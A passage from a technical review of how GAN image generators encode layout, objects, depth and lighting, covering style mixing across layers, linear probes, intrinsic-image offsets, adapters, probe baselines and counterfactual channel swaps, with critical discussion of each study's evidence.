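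Layout also depends on only a small part of w itself. In every generator Härkönen and colleagues examined, including models of bedrooms and churches, large changes of geometry and viewpoint were limited to the first 20 components. For a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, they fixed the first eight of the 512 components and randomised the rest. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while its appearance and the background varied. Fixing eight randomly chosen directions had no comparable effect. This is in some tension with the finding that even a colour direction changes the layout when applied to layers 0–1, but a direction fitted to examples may well contain a little of the leading components, which could explain the change.

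### From living room to bedroom to dining room

Yang and colleagues then examined what happens to the objects when the type of room changes. They generated 500 living rooms, moved the codes across the boundary to bedrooms and then across the boundary to dining rooms, and labelled every picture with a segmentation network. They compared the labels at each pixel before and after to count what each object had turned into.

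Sofas mostly became beds and pillows, and beds then became tables and chairs. Ceilings and floors mostly stayed as they were. Some objects that suit more than one room also stayed. In one example, a lamp at the left edge of a living room stayed in place when the room became a bedroom.

We would expect the furniture to change, because Yang and colleagues chose a direction that separates living rooms from bedrooms, and a classifier recognises those rooms largely by their furniture. It is more informative that the generator kept the rest of the room when it replaced the sofa with a bed. This means it can vary what fills a place in the room separately from the room's outline. We can't tell from the pixel counts whether one internal variable produces both the sofa and the bed, or whether one set of units switches off as another switches on.

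### How much the hierarchy covers

Later papers have treated the hierarchy as a general property of GANs. *EigenGAN* (2021) cites StyleGAN, Yang and colleagues, and the dissection work of Bau and colleagues as evidence for it. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still describes StyleGAN's early layers as setting pose and shape and its later layers as setting colour and fine details. The four-level version for scenes rests on narrower measurements than this general claim implies.

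"Layout" meant one number, the horizontal position of the corner where two walls meet, relative to the centre of the picture. Moving that corner from left to right is roughly equivalent to turning the camera. The measure leaves out ceiling height, room depth and furniture arrangement, which are also part of a room's layout. It does not apply outdoors, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change the layout of a church.

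In this experiment, "objects" meant the type of room. The segmentation results confirm that furniture changes with room type, but the experiment didn't move or add individual objects, such as a lamp or a chair. Zeroing the tree units of a church generator was a much more specific intervention on an object. The two lines of work do agree on where in the network objects are handled, since the 8×8 and 16×16 grids control room type here and also had the greatest variety of object units in a Progressive GAN.

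The layout and object results both come from the single generator trained on mixed rooms. For BigGAN, Yang and colleagues split the 12 layers into two halves and tested only attributes. Altering the upper half changed attributes the most. They could not test room type because BigGAN receives it as a class label. Progressive GAN has no layer-wise codes to test.

The borders between levels also differ from study to study. Karras and colleagues attributed viewpoint to the 4×4 and 8×8 grids, and the choice of furniture to the 16×16 and 32×32 grids. In Yang and colleagues' model, each property is set about one resolution earlier. The order of the properties is more reliable than their exact resolutions because it is the same in both studies.

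Other generators show a less clean split. *3D-aware Image Generation and Editing with Multi-modal Conditions* (2024) repeated style mixing in EG3D, a GAN that represents scenes in three dimensions, and used semantic labels to measure how much the shape changed when the crossover moved by one layer. The first seven layers set the basic shape but also some of the coarse appearance, and the last layers could only refine the texture.

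Part of the hierarchy is built into StyleGAN3, the 2021 successor to StyleGAN2, because its first code supplies explicit parameters for shifting and rotating the image. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) fixed the first two of its 16 codes and randomised the rest, and every face kept the same head pose. But changing only the second code altered the shape of the face and the eyes as well as the rotation. Giving each layer an independent random code produced unnatural pictures, so not every combination of codes is usable, even though the layers can be changed one group at a time.

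The layer-wise codes carry information that is useful outside the generator. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Hierarchical Features from Synthesizing Images*, trained an encoder to produce features like StyleGAN's layer-wise codes from a picture, and applied them to tasks that included predicting room layout. This supports the claim that such codes contain layout information, but does not test which layers control the layout.

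### How much follows from resolution

Early layers work on tiny grids and late layers on fine ones, so some of the hierarchy could follow from the architecture whatever the generator learns. *Generative Fields* puts numbers on this. In an image classifier, a unit's receptive field is the patch of the input picture that can affect it. The article inverts the idea and defines a generative field as the patch of the output picture that one position in a layer's input can affect. For a StyleGAN2 with layers 0 to 12, its width in pixels is

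$$g_L = 1 + \sum_{l=L}^{12}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=l}^{12}s_i$$

Here k is the width of the convolution, which is 3, and s is 2 for layers that double the grid and 1 for the others. The last layer has a field of 1 + 2 = 3 pixels. The layer before it doubles the grid and adds 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 7. Further back, the additions keep doubling. The published values can be set beside the groups from the mixed-room StyleGAN, although the two generators differ slightly in design:

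| Grid | Generative field in StyleGAN2 (pixels) | Property controlled in the mixed-room StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 506 | Layout |
| 8×8, 16×16 | 379 to 123 | Type of room |
| 32×32 to 128×128 | 91 to 11 | Attributes |
| 256×256 | 7 to 3 | Colour scheme |

The last layers can't rearrange a room because their fields are too small. Moving a wall corner across the picture means changing the picture's structure over dozens of pixels, but a position in these layers affects at most seven. These layers can still recolour the whole picture because a style applies to every position.

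The large fields do not explain why the first layers do not change colour, because a 4×4 layer can carry information about colour, as it has to in Progressive GAN. They also do not explain why different layers control room type and layout, since positions on the 8×8 grid can affect almost the whole picture and could in principle move the corner too. Resolution limits what each layer can control, and training determines what it controls within that limit.

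StyleGAN's design plausibly explains why the late layers control overall colour. Its normalisation removes each channel's average level and contrast at every layer, so a tint set early on would tend to disappear unless the generator encoded it in a spatial pattern. The late layers receive w directly and can set the tint without encoding it this way. Mixed training also discourages the generator from splitting control of colour between early and late layers, because the pictures would be mismatched whenever the two codes differed.

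*Generative Fields* also tested its theory on faces, which averaged 142 pixels from temple to temple. It used an editing network that copies the pose and expression of one face to another by adjusting StyleGAN2's style parameters, and kept the adjustments only in a chosen group of layers. It predicted that copying pose would require fields larger than the face, and copying expression would require smaller ones.

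| Layers still adjusted | Fields (pixels) | Identity kept (higher is better) | Expression error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 43–506 | 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
| 0–4 | 123–506 | 0.74 | 0.019 | 1.04 |
| 0–2 | 251–506 | 0.76 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 3–6 | 59–187 | 0.73 | 0.017 | 1.21 |
| 6–11 | 7–59 | 0.69 | 0.033 | 0.84 |

The expression errors fit the theory, since expression was poor when only layers 0–2 could change and much better with layers 3–6. The pose errors fit only partly, because layers 0–2 gave the best pose, as predicted, but layers 6–11 came second, although their fields are far too small to turn a head. The pictures show that the editor had reached this result by tearing and pulling the faces until the pose detector reported a match. So the pose figures alone don't confirm the theory, and the experiment, an average over 100 edits, provides no direct evidence about scenes.

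A better way to separate resolution from depth is to study a generator whose layers all have the same resolution. *Image Generators with Conditionally-Independent Pixel Synthesis* (Anokhin, Demochkin and colleagues, 2020) describes one called CIPS. It has 14 layers that receive w much as StyleGAN2's do, but it doesn't convolve over neighbouring positions or enlarge the grid. It calculates each pixel separately from w and the pixel's coordinates, so every layer has a generative field of one pixel. Its picture quality was similar to StyleGAN2's, with a better FID on LSUN churches (2.92 against 3.86) and a worse one on faces (4.38 against 3.83).

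*PixelFolder* (2022), which presents a related generator, reports that CIPS also allows style mixing by groups of layers. If the early layers of CIPS control layout and the late ones colour, then small early grids could not be the cause, and the number of processing steps left before the output would be the more likely explanation. The statement in *PixelFolder* does not establish this, because codes can be mixed whatever each group of layers controls. Running the re-scoring procedure on the layers of a CIPS generator trained on rooms would test it directly.

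Even in ordinary StyleGANs, the layers are less orderly than the word "hierarchy" can suggest. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) found that details in StyleGAN2 often do not move with the objects they belong to, as they would if early layers fixed the layout and later ones filled it in. When the code changes gradually and an animal's head moves, much of its fur stays at the same pixel coordinates. The coarse features mainly control whether fine detail is present, and the later layers set its exact position partly from other cues, including the image borders.

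## Reading object labels, depth and lighting out of the generator

Exchanging layer-wise codes shows which layers control a property. Other researchers leave the image unchanged, record the generator's activations, and use a probe to try to predict from them what each pixel shows or how far away it is. The interesting question is how simple the probe can be, since a powerful enough one is bound to succeed.

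### Labels from a single matrix

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried about the simplest probe possible. Let x_i be the feature map of layer i. A matrix T_i, with one row per object class, turns the channel values at each position into one score per class. The method enlarges the scores from every layer to the size of the picture and adds them up:

$$S = \sum_{i} u^{\uparrow}_i(T_i\, x_i)$$

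Here u↑ denotes enlargement by interpolation, and each pixel gets the class with the highest total. Interpolation only averages neighbouring values, so enlarging the feature maps before applying the matrices gives the same result. The method is therefore equivalent to stacking the enlarged feature maps into one long vector per pixel and multiplying each vector by the same matrix. For a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the vector has 5,568 values and there are 15 classes, so the matrix has 83,520 weights.

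Each class then corresponds to one direction in the space of stacked activations. In the two-channel layer described earlier, the matrix would recover the sum A + B, which random rotations would almost never do.

For each generator, Xu and Zheng trained the matrix on 51,200 generated pictures, labelled by a segmentation network, and tested it on 10,000 more. They compared it with two nonlinear extractors. One passes each feature map through three convolutional layers before adding up the results. The other combines the feature maps step by step from coarse to fine, as a generator does. The scores are mean IoU in percent, averaged over the classes:

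| Generator | Pictures | Linear | Nonlinear, layers separate | Nonlinear, coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 |

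The linear extractor comes within 4% of the best score for StyleGAN2 and Progressive GAN, and within 8% for StyleGAN. Xu and Zheng concluded that GANs encode object classes linearly, but the nonlinear extractors may not have performed as well as they could. The coarse-to-fine extractor is far more flexible than the linear one, which is a single matrix, yet it did worse on all six scene generators. All three extractors had the same training schedule of 6,656 steps, and a nonlinear model might need a longer or different one.

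The scores behind these averages also vary widely between classes. In StyleGAN2's bedrooms, the linear extractor scored 91 for beds and walls, 67 for tables, 59 for lamps, 42 for curtains and 12 for flowers. In its churches, it scored 97 for sky, 88 for buildings and 76 for trees, but only 18 for people and 13 for cars. Some of the low scores may come from errors in the segmentation network, whose predictions were used as the correct answers. On this evidence, large surfaces and main objects can be read linearly from the generator, but the case for small or rare objects is much weaker.

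The scores also depend on which classes are counted. For bedrooms and churches, Xu and Zheng kept only classes that at least one extractor had predicted with an IoU above 10%. This removes objects that the generator never draws, as intended, but also any that it draws and the extractors can't identify. It also makes average scores misleading to compare between generators, because the averages can cover different classes. For churches, Progressive GAN's score of 51.3 averages six classes, while StyleGAN2's 37.7 averages eleven. On trees, which are in both lists, StyleGAN2 scored 76 and Progressive GAN scored 45.

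The extractor also needs few examples. Trained on only 16 labelled pictures, it reached 88% of its full score for StyleGAN2's faces, 78% for bedrooms and 73% for churches. With a single picture, it reached 70%, 40% and 52%. Sixteen pictures of 256×256 pixels contain about a million labelled pixels, though most are nearly identical to their neighbours. If the generator encoded beds differently in every room, training on 16 rooms would help little with the next 10,000. The results from small training sets are therefore better evidence of an orderly representation than the full scores are.

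### Which layers carry the labels

The method stacks nearly all the layers, so a good score doesn't show which layers the labels come from. A pixel's vector includes values from the middle layers, where dissection found most object units, and from the last layers, which nearly determine the pixel's colour. Sky above a church might be labelled correctly from its colour alone.

In an appendix, Xu and Zheng looked at the layers separately by adding a training term, weighted 0.1 per layer, that required each layer's own scores to form a reasonable segmentation. In the resulting pictures, object outlines became sharper from the first layer to the last, and the layers richest in object classes were often near the middle. This agrees with the dissection of Progressive GAN, but Xu and Zheng judged it from example images and gave no score for each layer. They also trained all the layers together.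 Training a separate extractor for each layer would show how much that layer can provide by itself, but it required too much computation.

Even a layer-by-layer score would not show whether the generator uses these directions. Subtracting one of them from the activations, as suggested earlier for autoencoder features, would test that. Xu and Zheng took a less direct approach, specifying where the bed, windows and walls should be and then adjusting the latent code until the extractor's labels matched the plan. The bedrooms they show follow their plans well, but over 100 plans the mean IoU between the plan and the finished picture was only 21.7% with an extractor trained on eight pictures.

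When they guided the same search with the full segmentation network, the score fell further, to 17.3%, even though that network also did the scoring. For churches the order was reversed (19.6% against 23.1%). The extractor is evidently a useful guide for such a search, but, as with the latent-code edits in *Rosetta Neurons*, the result can't show that the generator uses the extractor's directions to place the bed.

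### Finding the classes without labels

A matrix trained on labels can only find the classes in those labels. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2022) examines whether the classes also form natural groups that an algorithm could find without labels.

Xu, Zhang and Hu tested whether each class clusters around a central point by averaging the activation vectors of each class and assigning every pixel to the class with the nearest average. On StyleGAN2's faces, this gave a mean IoU of 49.6%, compared with 82.7% for a linear classifier. The gap was similar for StyleGAN (46.6% against 73.8%) and Progressive GAN (41.8% against 69.3%).

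The two-channel layer shows how a class can be easy to separate but badly described by its centre. If trees have an average brightness of −1 and everything else an average of 1, the centre of the trees is (0, 2) and the centre of the rest is (1, −1). A tree with a brightness of 1 has the activations (2, 0). It lies 2.83 from the tree centre and 1.41 from the other, so the nearest-centre rule misclassifies it. A linear classifier still gets it right because its channels sum to 2, as they do for every tree.

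The new algorithm, KLiSH, therefore groups activations by how well a flat boundary separates them:

1. Divide the activation vectors into many small clusters, for example 100, using the standard K-means method.
2. For each cluster, train a linear SVM to separate it from all the others, and measure the IoU between the SVM's predictions and the cluster.
3. Take the cluster with the lowest IoU and merge it with the one whose SVM responds most similarly across the pixels.
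4. Train new SVMs and repeat.

An extra step at the start removes clusters that span several classes, such as a strip around the ear that contained parts of the ear, hair and face. KLiSH did better than existing clustering methods in most tests, which covered subjects including portraits, cars and animals.

The final groups are linearly separable because the algorithm selects for that property. It is more informative that many of them correspond to parts people would name, since the algorithm never received a label. People still have to decide when to stop the merging, which otherwise continues until very few groups are left. Portraits and cars also have a fairly fixed set of parts, so a bedroom or a street would be a harder test.

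### Depth maps from a fixed offset

Object labels leave out the geometry and lighting of a scene. Computer vision researchers describe these with intrinsic images, each of which maps one physical property at every pixel. A depth map gives the distance to the surface, and a map of surface normals gives the direction the surface faces. Albedo is the surface's own colour, and shading is the effect of light falling on it. Multiplying albedo by shading gives approximately the original picture.

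Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, used no probe at all. They took a StyleGAN that other researchers had trained on photographs of bedrooms and searched for a change to its layer-wise codes that would make it draw a depth map in place of the picture. If w⁺ stands for all the layer-wise codes together and P for an existing network that estimates depth, the search minimises

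$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, G(w^{+} + d) - P(G(w^{+})) \,\big\rVert_1$$

The same offset d turns any bedroom the generator can produce into a depth map of that bedroom, without changing the network's weights. The search for d typically used about 2,000 rooms, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes on one graphics processor. Other offsets gave surface normals, albedo, shading, and masks of single objects such as lamps.

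A StyleGAN that generates 256×256 images usually has 14 layer-wise codes of 512 numbers each, so an offset has only 7,168 numbers, compared with 24.7 million weights in the network. So few numbers could hardly contain a method for estimating depth from scratch, so the offset must rely mostly on what the generator already computes.

Nobody has measured the depth of a room that doesn't exist, so Bhattad and colleagues compared the maps with the predictions of a reference network: ZoeDepth for depth and Omnidata-v2 for normals. They scored other published networks in the same way (lower is better):

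| Method | Depth error | Normals error |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN with an offset | 0.1019 | 0.0834 |
| Omnidata-v2 | 0.1237 | (reference) |
| Omnidata-v1 | 0.1280 | 0.0501 |
| Cross-task consistency | 0.1390 | 0.0502 |
| Baseline for cross-task consistency | 0.1388 | 0.0511 |

StyleGAN scored better on depth than networks built to estimate it, but the score measures agreement with ZoeDepth, and the search had tuned StyleGAN's offset for that agreement. The other networks were not tuned this way. If ZoeDepth consistently places the far wall too near, the search will favor an offset that does the same, and a network that places the wall correctly will score worse. The result therefore shows that StyleGAN can imitate ZoeDepth closely with a fixed offset, but not that its depth maps are more accurate than those of Omnidata-v2.

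Despite the same advantage, the error on normals was about two thirds higher than those of the other networks. Some of the agreement on depth could also come from the typical shape of a bedroom, since floors near the bottom of a picture are usually close and back walls are usually far away. Scoring a single average depth map against every bedroom would help show how much.

For single objects, the reference labels came from a segmentation network called EVA-2. The offsets reached a mean IoU of 82.0% over beds, pillows, lamps, windows and paintings, compared with 87.7% for DPT, a large network trained for such tasks. Lamps scored lowest, at 71.9%. In some pictures the offset marked lamps that EVA-2 had missed, and the score counts these as errors.

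Bhattad and colleagues found the albedo and shading offsets independently, without aiming for the product of the two maps to match the original picture. The product therefore serves as a check, and it reproduced the picture more closely than the product of the reference network's maps did. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an albedo map that copied the picture and a shading map that was white everywhere would also match it perfectly without separating albedo from shading.

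### Do lighting and shape vary separately?

The test most relevant to composition combined two offsets. Bhattad and colleagues applied 16 known offsets that change lighting to each of 214 rooms, then added the offset for normals. Moving a lamp does not change which way a wall faces, so the normals should stay the same. StyleGAN's normals were highly stable, while those that the specialised networks estimated from the relit pictures changed by 8 degrees on average and by up to 14 in the outliers.

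If this stability is real, the generator keeps shape and lighting apart in its codes to a useful degree, because changing one leaves the other readable in the same way. Two other explanations need to be ruled out. StyleGAN's normals may be more stable because they are blurrier, since a blurred map changes less than a detailed one, and a map that was identical for every picture would not change at all. Bhattad and colleagues note that these normals are less sharp than those of the other methods. The relighting offsets might also alter the shape of the room slightly, in which case some of the change that the specialised networks detected would be real.

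The offsets were unreliable for photographs. To edit a photograph with a GAN, researchers first search for a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. Adding the depth offset to such a code often failed to produce the right depth map. Bhattad and colleagues attribute this to inversion methods, which find codes unlike those the generator normally receives. The offsets therefore work on the generator's own pictures, but they can't yet be checked on photographs of rooms with measured depth.

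### Small adapters in several kinds of generator

A fixed offset depends on StyleGAN's orderly codes. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, wanted a method that would work on other designs too. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a network's existing weights. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

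$$o = Wa + W_u W_l\, a$$

The matrix W_l reduces the input to a few numbers, usually eight here, and W_u expands them again. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the correction has 2 × 8 × 512 = 8,192 weights, while W has 262,144. Du and colleagues kept W fixed and trained one set of adapters for each type of map. The generator then outputs surface normals, for example, through the same final layer that otherwise outputs colours.

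In StyleGAN2, the adapters sit where the network turns w into style parameters. A layer's style parameters are s = Aw + b. Adding an offset d to w gives s + Ad, so every picture gets the same shift. An adapter instead gives s + W_uW_l w, so the shift depends on the scene. On 500 generated bedrooms, the adapter cut one error score for normals from 46.65 with the fixed offset to 23.55, and another from 16.64 to 10.92.

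The adapter's success is also weaker evidence about the generator. The adapter has about 140,000 weights, roughly twenty times as many numbers as an offset, so more of that success could come from what the adapter itself has learned.

The targets were again the predictions of existing networks. Lower errors are better:

| Generator | Pictures | Normals (degrees) | Depth | Albedo | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
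| VQGAN | Faces | 19.97 | 0.182 | 0.035 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.93 | 0.153 | 0.028 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.28 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.94 | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.09 | 0.218 | 0.107 | 0.0119 |

VQGAN is a hybrid that predicts a picture as a sequence of codes and then decodes them into pixels. Du and colleagues judged the maps from the StyleGAN2 bedroom model to be good for all four properties. The face models were only partly successful on depth. StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet failed on all four properties, a failure they attributed to the poor quality of its pictures.

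They also concluded that better generators contain better intrinsic images. On faces, VQGAN has an FID of 9.6, StyleGAN2 3.62 and StyleGAN-XL 2.19. The errors for normals and depth fall in that order, but the errors for shading rise, and the error for albedo hardly changes between the two StyleGANs. Three models of different design are too few to establish a correlation. Some of the pattern could also come from the reference networks, which presumably give less reliable targets for less realistic pictures, just as the segmentation network detected sky in distorted bedrooms.

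The shading scores are not very reliable by themselves. StyleGAN-XL's error is slightly lower on ImageNet (0.0119) than on faces (0.0125), even though the extraction, judged by eye, failed on ImageNet and succeeded on faces.

### What a successful readout proves

Researchers who study language models also had to work out how much of a high score is due to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed adding a control task, which has the same form as the real one but random answers. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, from a list of 45 tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a tag drawn at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be tag 12 and "run" always tag 31. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying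 each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a small neural network did equally well on the real task, but very differently on the control:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
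|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe could memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Comparing a generator's layers by probe accuracy alone could mislead in the same way.

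*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that control tasks, which use random tags, are quite unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one tag, and the best strategy is to memorise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probe was run on an untrained model, which means that this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one.

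Memorisation is a minor concern for the GAN label extractor, because a matrix of some 80,000 weights can't memorise the billions of pixels in 51,200 pictures, and the test pictures were new. The more serious concern is that the labels may be readable from simple properties, much as a probe could find "railroad" in the codes of bedrooms that contain no railroads. Two further baselines would test for this. One is a linear classifier given only each pixel's colour and position. The other runs the finished pictures through a convolutional network with random weights and fits the same kind of matrix to its stacked feature maps. The margin by which the generator's activations outperform both baselines would measure what training contributed.

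As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would make StyleGAN swap the left and right halves of a picture, and found none. They took this as evidence that StyleGAN isn't a general image processor and that depth and albedo are special to it. But the swap is a poor comparison because a style changes each channel in the same way at every position, so it is badly suited to moving the contents of one half to the other, whatever the generator has learned. Depth, normals and albedo don't require this movement, since each value stays at the pixel it describes. A fairer control would also stay in place but have no physical meaning, such as a map that gives each small patch of colour and texture a random shade of grey.

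The other control is an untrained network. Du and colleagues trained their adapters on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, after replacing its weights with random ones. The adapters then failed to produce surface normals, so in that model they depend on what the network learned in training. Du and colleagues did not repeat the test on a GAN, where it is less straightforward because an untrained generator outputs noise, which has no depth to recover. An experimenter could instead take the depth maps of a trained generator's rooms and train adapters in an untrained copy to produce the same maps from the same codes.

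Du and colleagues also compared their adapters with a linear probe, again on Stable Diffusion. With 250 labelled examples, the two had similar errors for surface normals (27.7 degrees for the adapters and 29.1 for the probe). With 4,000, the adapters' error fell to 20.3 degrees, while the probe's barely changed, at 28.5. Du and colleagues suggest that the information is spread through the network and that a probe that reads each layer separately can't combine it. The adapters could equally well have used the extra examples to learn part of the task.

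Du and colleagues also applied the same method to DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled photographs and does not generate images. On photographs with measured geometry, its average error for surface normals was 19.7 degrees, compared with 20.3 for Stable Diffusion and 18.9 for the supervised network that provided the training targets. A network can therefore represent the shape of a scene without generating images. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how generators use this information when they produce a picture.

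Readouts support the weakest of the four claims about composition, that a simple model can read a property out of the generator's internal values. The relighting test goes a little further, because it depends on combining two changes. To show that the generator uses depth to draw the room, an experimenter would have to change the depth information, leave everything else as it was, and find the furniture nearer or farther away in the picture.

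### Current generators as vision models

In 2026 several groups turned large image and video generators into general vision systems. None of these generators is a GAN, so the results aren't direct evidence about StyleGAN, but they take the same idea much further and test it on real photographs.

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro on its original data, mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks. Each task was posed as a picture to draw. For example, a user can ask the resulting model, Vision Banana, to paint every skateboard pure yellow, and a program then extracts the skateboard mask from the yellow pixels.

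Depth requires a code that converts distances into colours and back. Gabeur and colleagues first compress a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

One metre becomes 0.17, ten metres 0.75 and a hundred metres 0.99, so nearby objects get most of the range. Each number corresponds to a colour on a fixed path from black to white. Each colour on the path stands for one distance, so the model's output image can be converted back into metres.

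| Task | Vision Banana | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes (mean IoU, higher is better) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Depth, four collections (share of pixels within a factor of 1.25) | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Surface normals, four collections (degrees, lower is better) | 18.9 | 19.6 (Lotus-2) |

Neither Vision Banana nor SAM 3 had trained on that collection of street scenes. A model trained on it scored 84.2. These scores come from comparisons with human labels and measured distances, whereas the scores for StyleGAN's offsets relied on the same reference network that guided the training.

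Gabeur and colleagues argue that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that the extra training only unlocked them, mainly because the training was light and the model still generates images as well as before. People preferred its images to the original model's in 53.5% of comparisons, and its edits in 47.8%. These results are good evidence that the training did not destroy old abilities, but weaker evidence that the new ones were there beforehand, since a large network can learn a new task without forgetting the others.

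A comparison with other networks comes closer to settling this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, converted a text-to-video diffusion model into one that outputs depth, normals or object masks in a single pass. After the same depth-estimation training, it did better than V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2, two networks that had learned from video by predicting hidden parts of it. The converted model's advantage must come from what it had before that shared training, but this could include the amount and variety of video it had learned from as well as its training to generate video. The model also matched leading specialised systems with 7 to 500 times less training data, and after training only on synthetic videos of people it could handle real footage of animals and robots.

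Such systems add far more trained components than an offset does. In *Generative Models are Generalist Multi-Task Dense Predictors* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the video generator stays frozen, but each task has its own adapters in every attention layer, a module that merges two kinds of features, and a prediction network that enlarges the result in three steps. The paper's results measure how useful a generator's features are for building a good depth predictor. StyleGAN's fixed offset still tests more directly whether depth can be read from a generator's features with almost no further computation.

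## Recombining parts of different images

The strongest of the four claims about composition is that parts combine freely. Probing cannot test this, because a probe can recover objects and depth from a generator's activations whether or not the generator can put an object into a new setting. The most direct test is to replace some of the activations from one image with the corresponding activations from another, then let the later layers finish the image. Unlike ablation and insertion, a swap uses only values that the generator has produced itself, so if the result looks wrong, the combination is the cause.

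### When a group of channels is a module

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, defined what a successful swap requires. Divide the channels of one layer into a group E and the rest. Let 𝒱 be the set of all activations the layer can produce from any latent code, and let 𝒱_E and 𝒱_rest be the sets of values that each part can take. The group is modular if

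$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_{E} \times \mathcal{V}_{\text{rest}}$$

This means that every value of the group can occur with every value of the rest. Two units are modular if their activations fill a square, but not if they lie on a circle, as in the earlier example.

An intervention is faithful if the unmodified generator could have produced the resulting image from some latent code. Besserve and colleagues proved that changing a modular group is faithful whenever the new values are ones the group can normally take.

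Exact modularity is hard to achieve. The simplest way to guarantee it is to make the group of channels and the remaining channels depend on different numbers in the latent code, but in most generators every channel depends on the whole code. One of the tested generators has a code of 150 numbers, so the activations of any layer have at most 150 degrees of freedom. Exactly modular face and hair channels would have to divide these between them, perhaps 90 and 60. If each group depended on all 150, recombining them freely would require 300. Real generators can probably be only approximately modular, and the swapped images show how close they come.

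Faithfulness also differs from composition in the ordinary sense. If a generator could never produce an ostrich in a living room without a swap, a swap that produced one would count as unfaithful, however convincing the image looked. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful swaps can produce either artifacts or sensible pictures of things that were absent from the model's training data.

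### Finding the groups

Besserve and colleagues found candidate groups without labels or a segmentation network:

1. Generate two pictures from independent codes. Generate the first again with one channel's map taken from the second, and record how much each pixel changes.
2. Repeat this for many pairs and average the absolute changes. The result is the channel's influence map.
3. Smooth each map, then set the quarter of its pixels with the largest values to 1 and the others to 0.
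4. Stack the maps into a matrix S with one row per channel, and factor it as S ≈ WH by non-negative matrix factorisation. Each row of H is a template, such as the region around the hair, and W contains the weight of each template in each channel's map.
5. Assign each channel to its most heavily weighted template, then swap all the channels in a cluster together. The resulting picture is called a hybrid.

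If Y(z₁) is the original picture and Y_E(z₁, z₂) is the picture with group E taken from the second code, the influence map is

$$\mathrm{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|\,Y_{E}(z_1, z_2) - Y(z_1)\,\big|$$

The factorisation allows no negative numbers, so templates can add up but never cancel, which tends to produce separate regions. A channel with weights of 0.7 for face, 0.2 for hair and 0.1 for background goes in the face cluster, where its weight is largest. Assigning each channel to a single cluster discards information, since some maps spread over several regions.

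For a simplified network with one hidden layer, Besserve and colleagues proved that the factorisation recovers the true modules if each module has some part of the picture that it alone influences. Cropped portraits roughly fit that condition, because hair is nearly always at the top and the face in the middle. Bedrooms fit it less well, because a bed can be on the left in one picture and on the right in the next, which would blur the average map of a bed channel. Besserve and colleagues did not test a generator of rooms or churches.

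### Faces, birds and bears

The clearest clusters came from a β-VAE, not a GAN, which Besserve and colleagues trained on photographs of celebrities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by compressing pictures into codes and reconstructing them, and the β version adjusts how strongly training pushes the numbers in the code to be independent. When they grouped the network's channels into three clusters, the clusters corresponded to background, face and hair. To test whether this division was stable, they clustered two overlapping selections of channels, each containing two thirds of the total, and compared the labels on the shared third. More than 90% of the labels agreed, but agreement fell considerably with four clusters.

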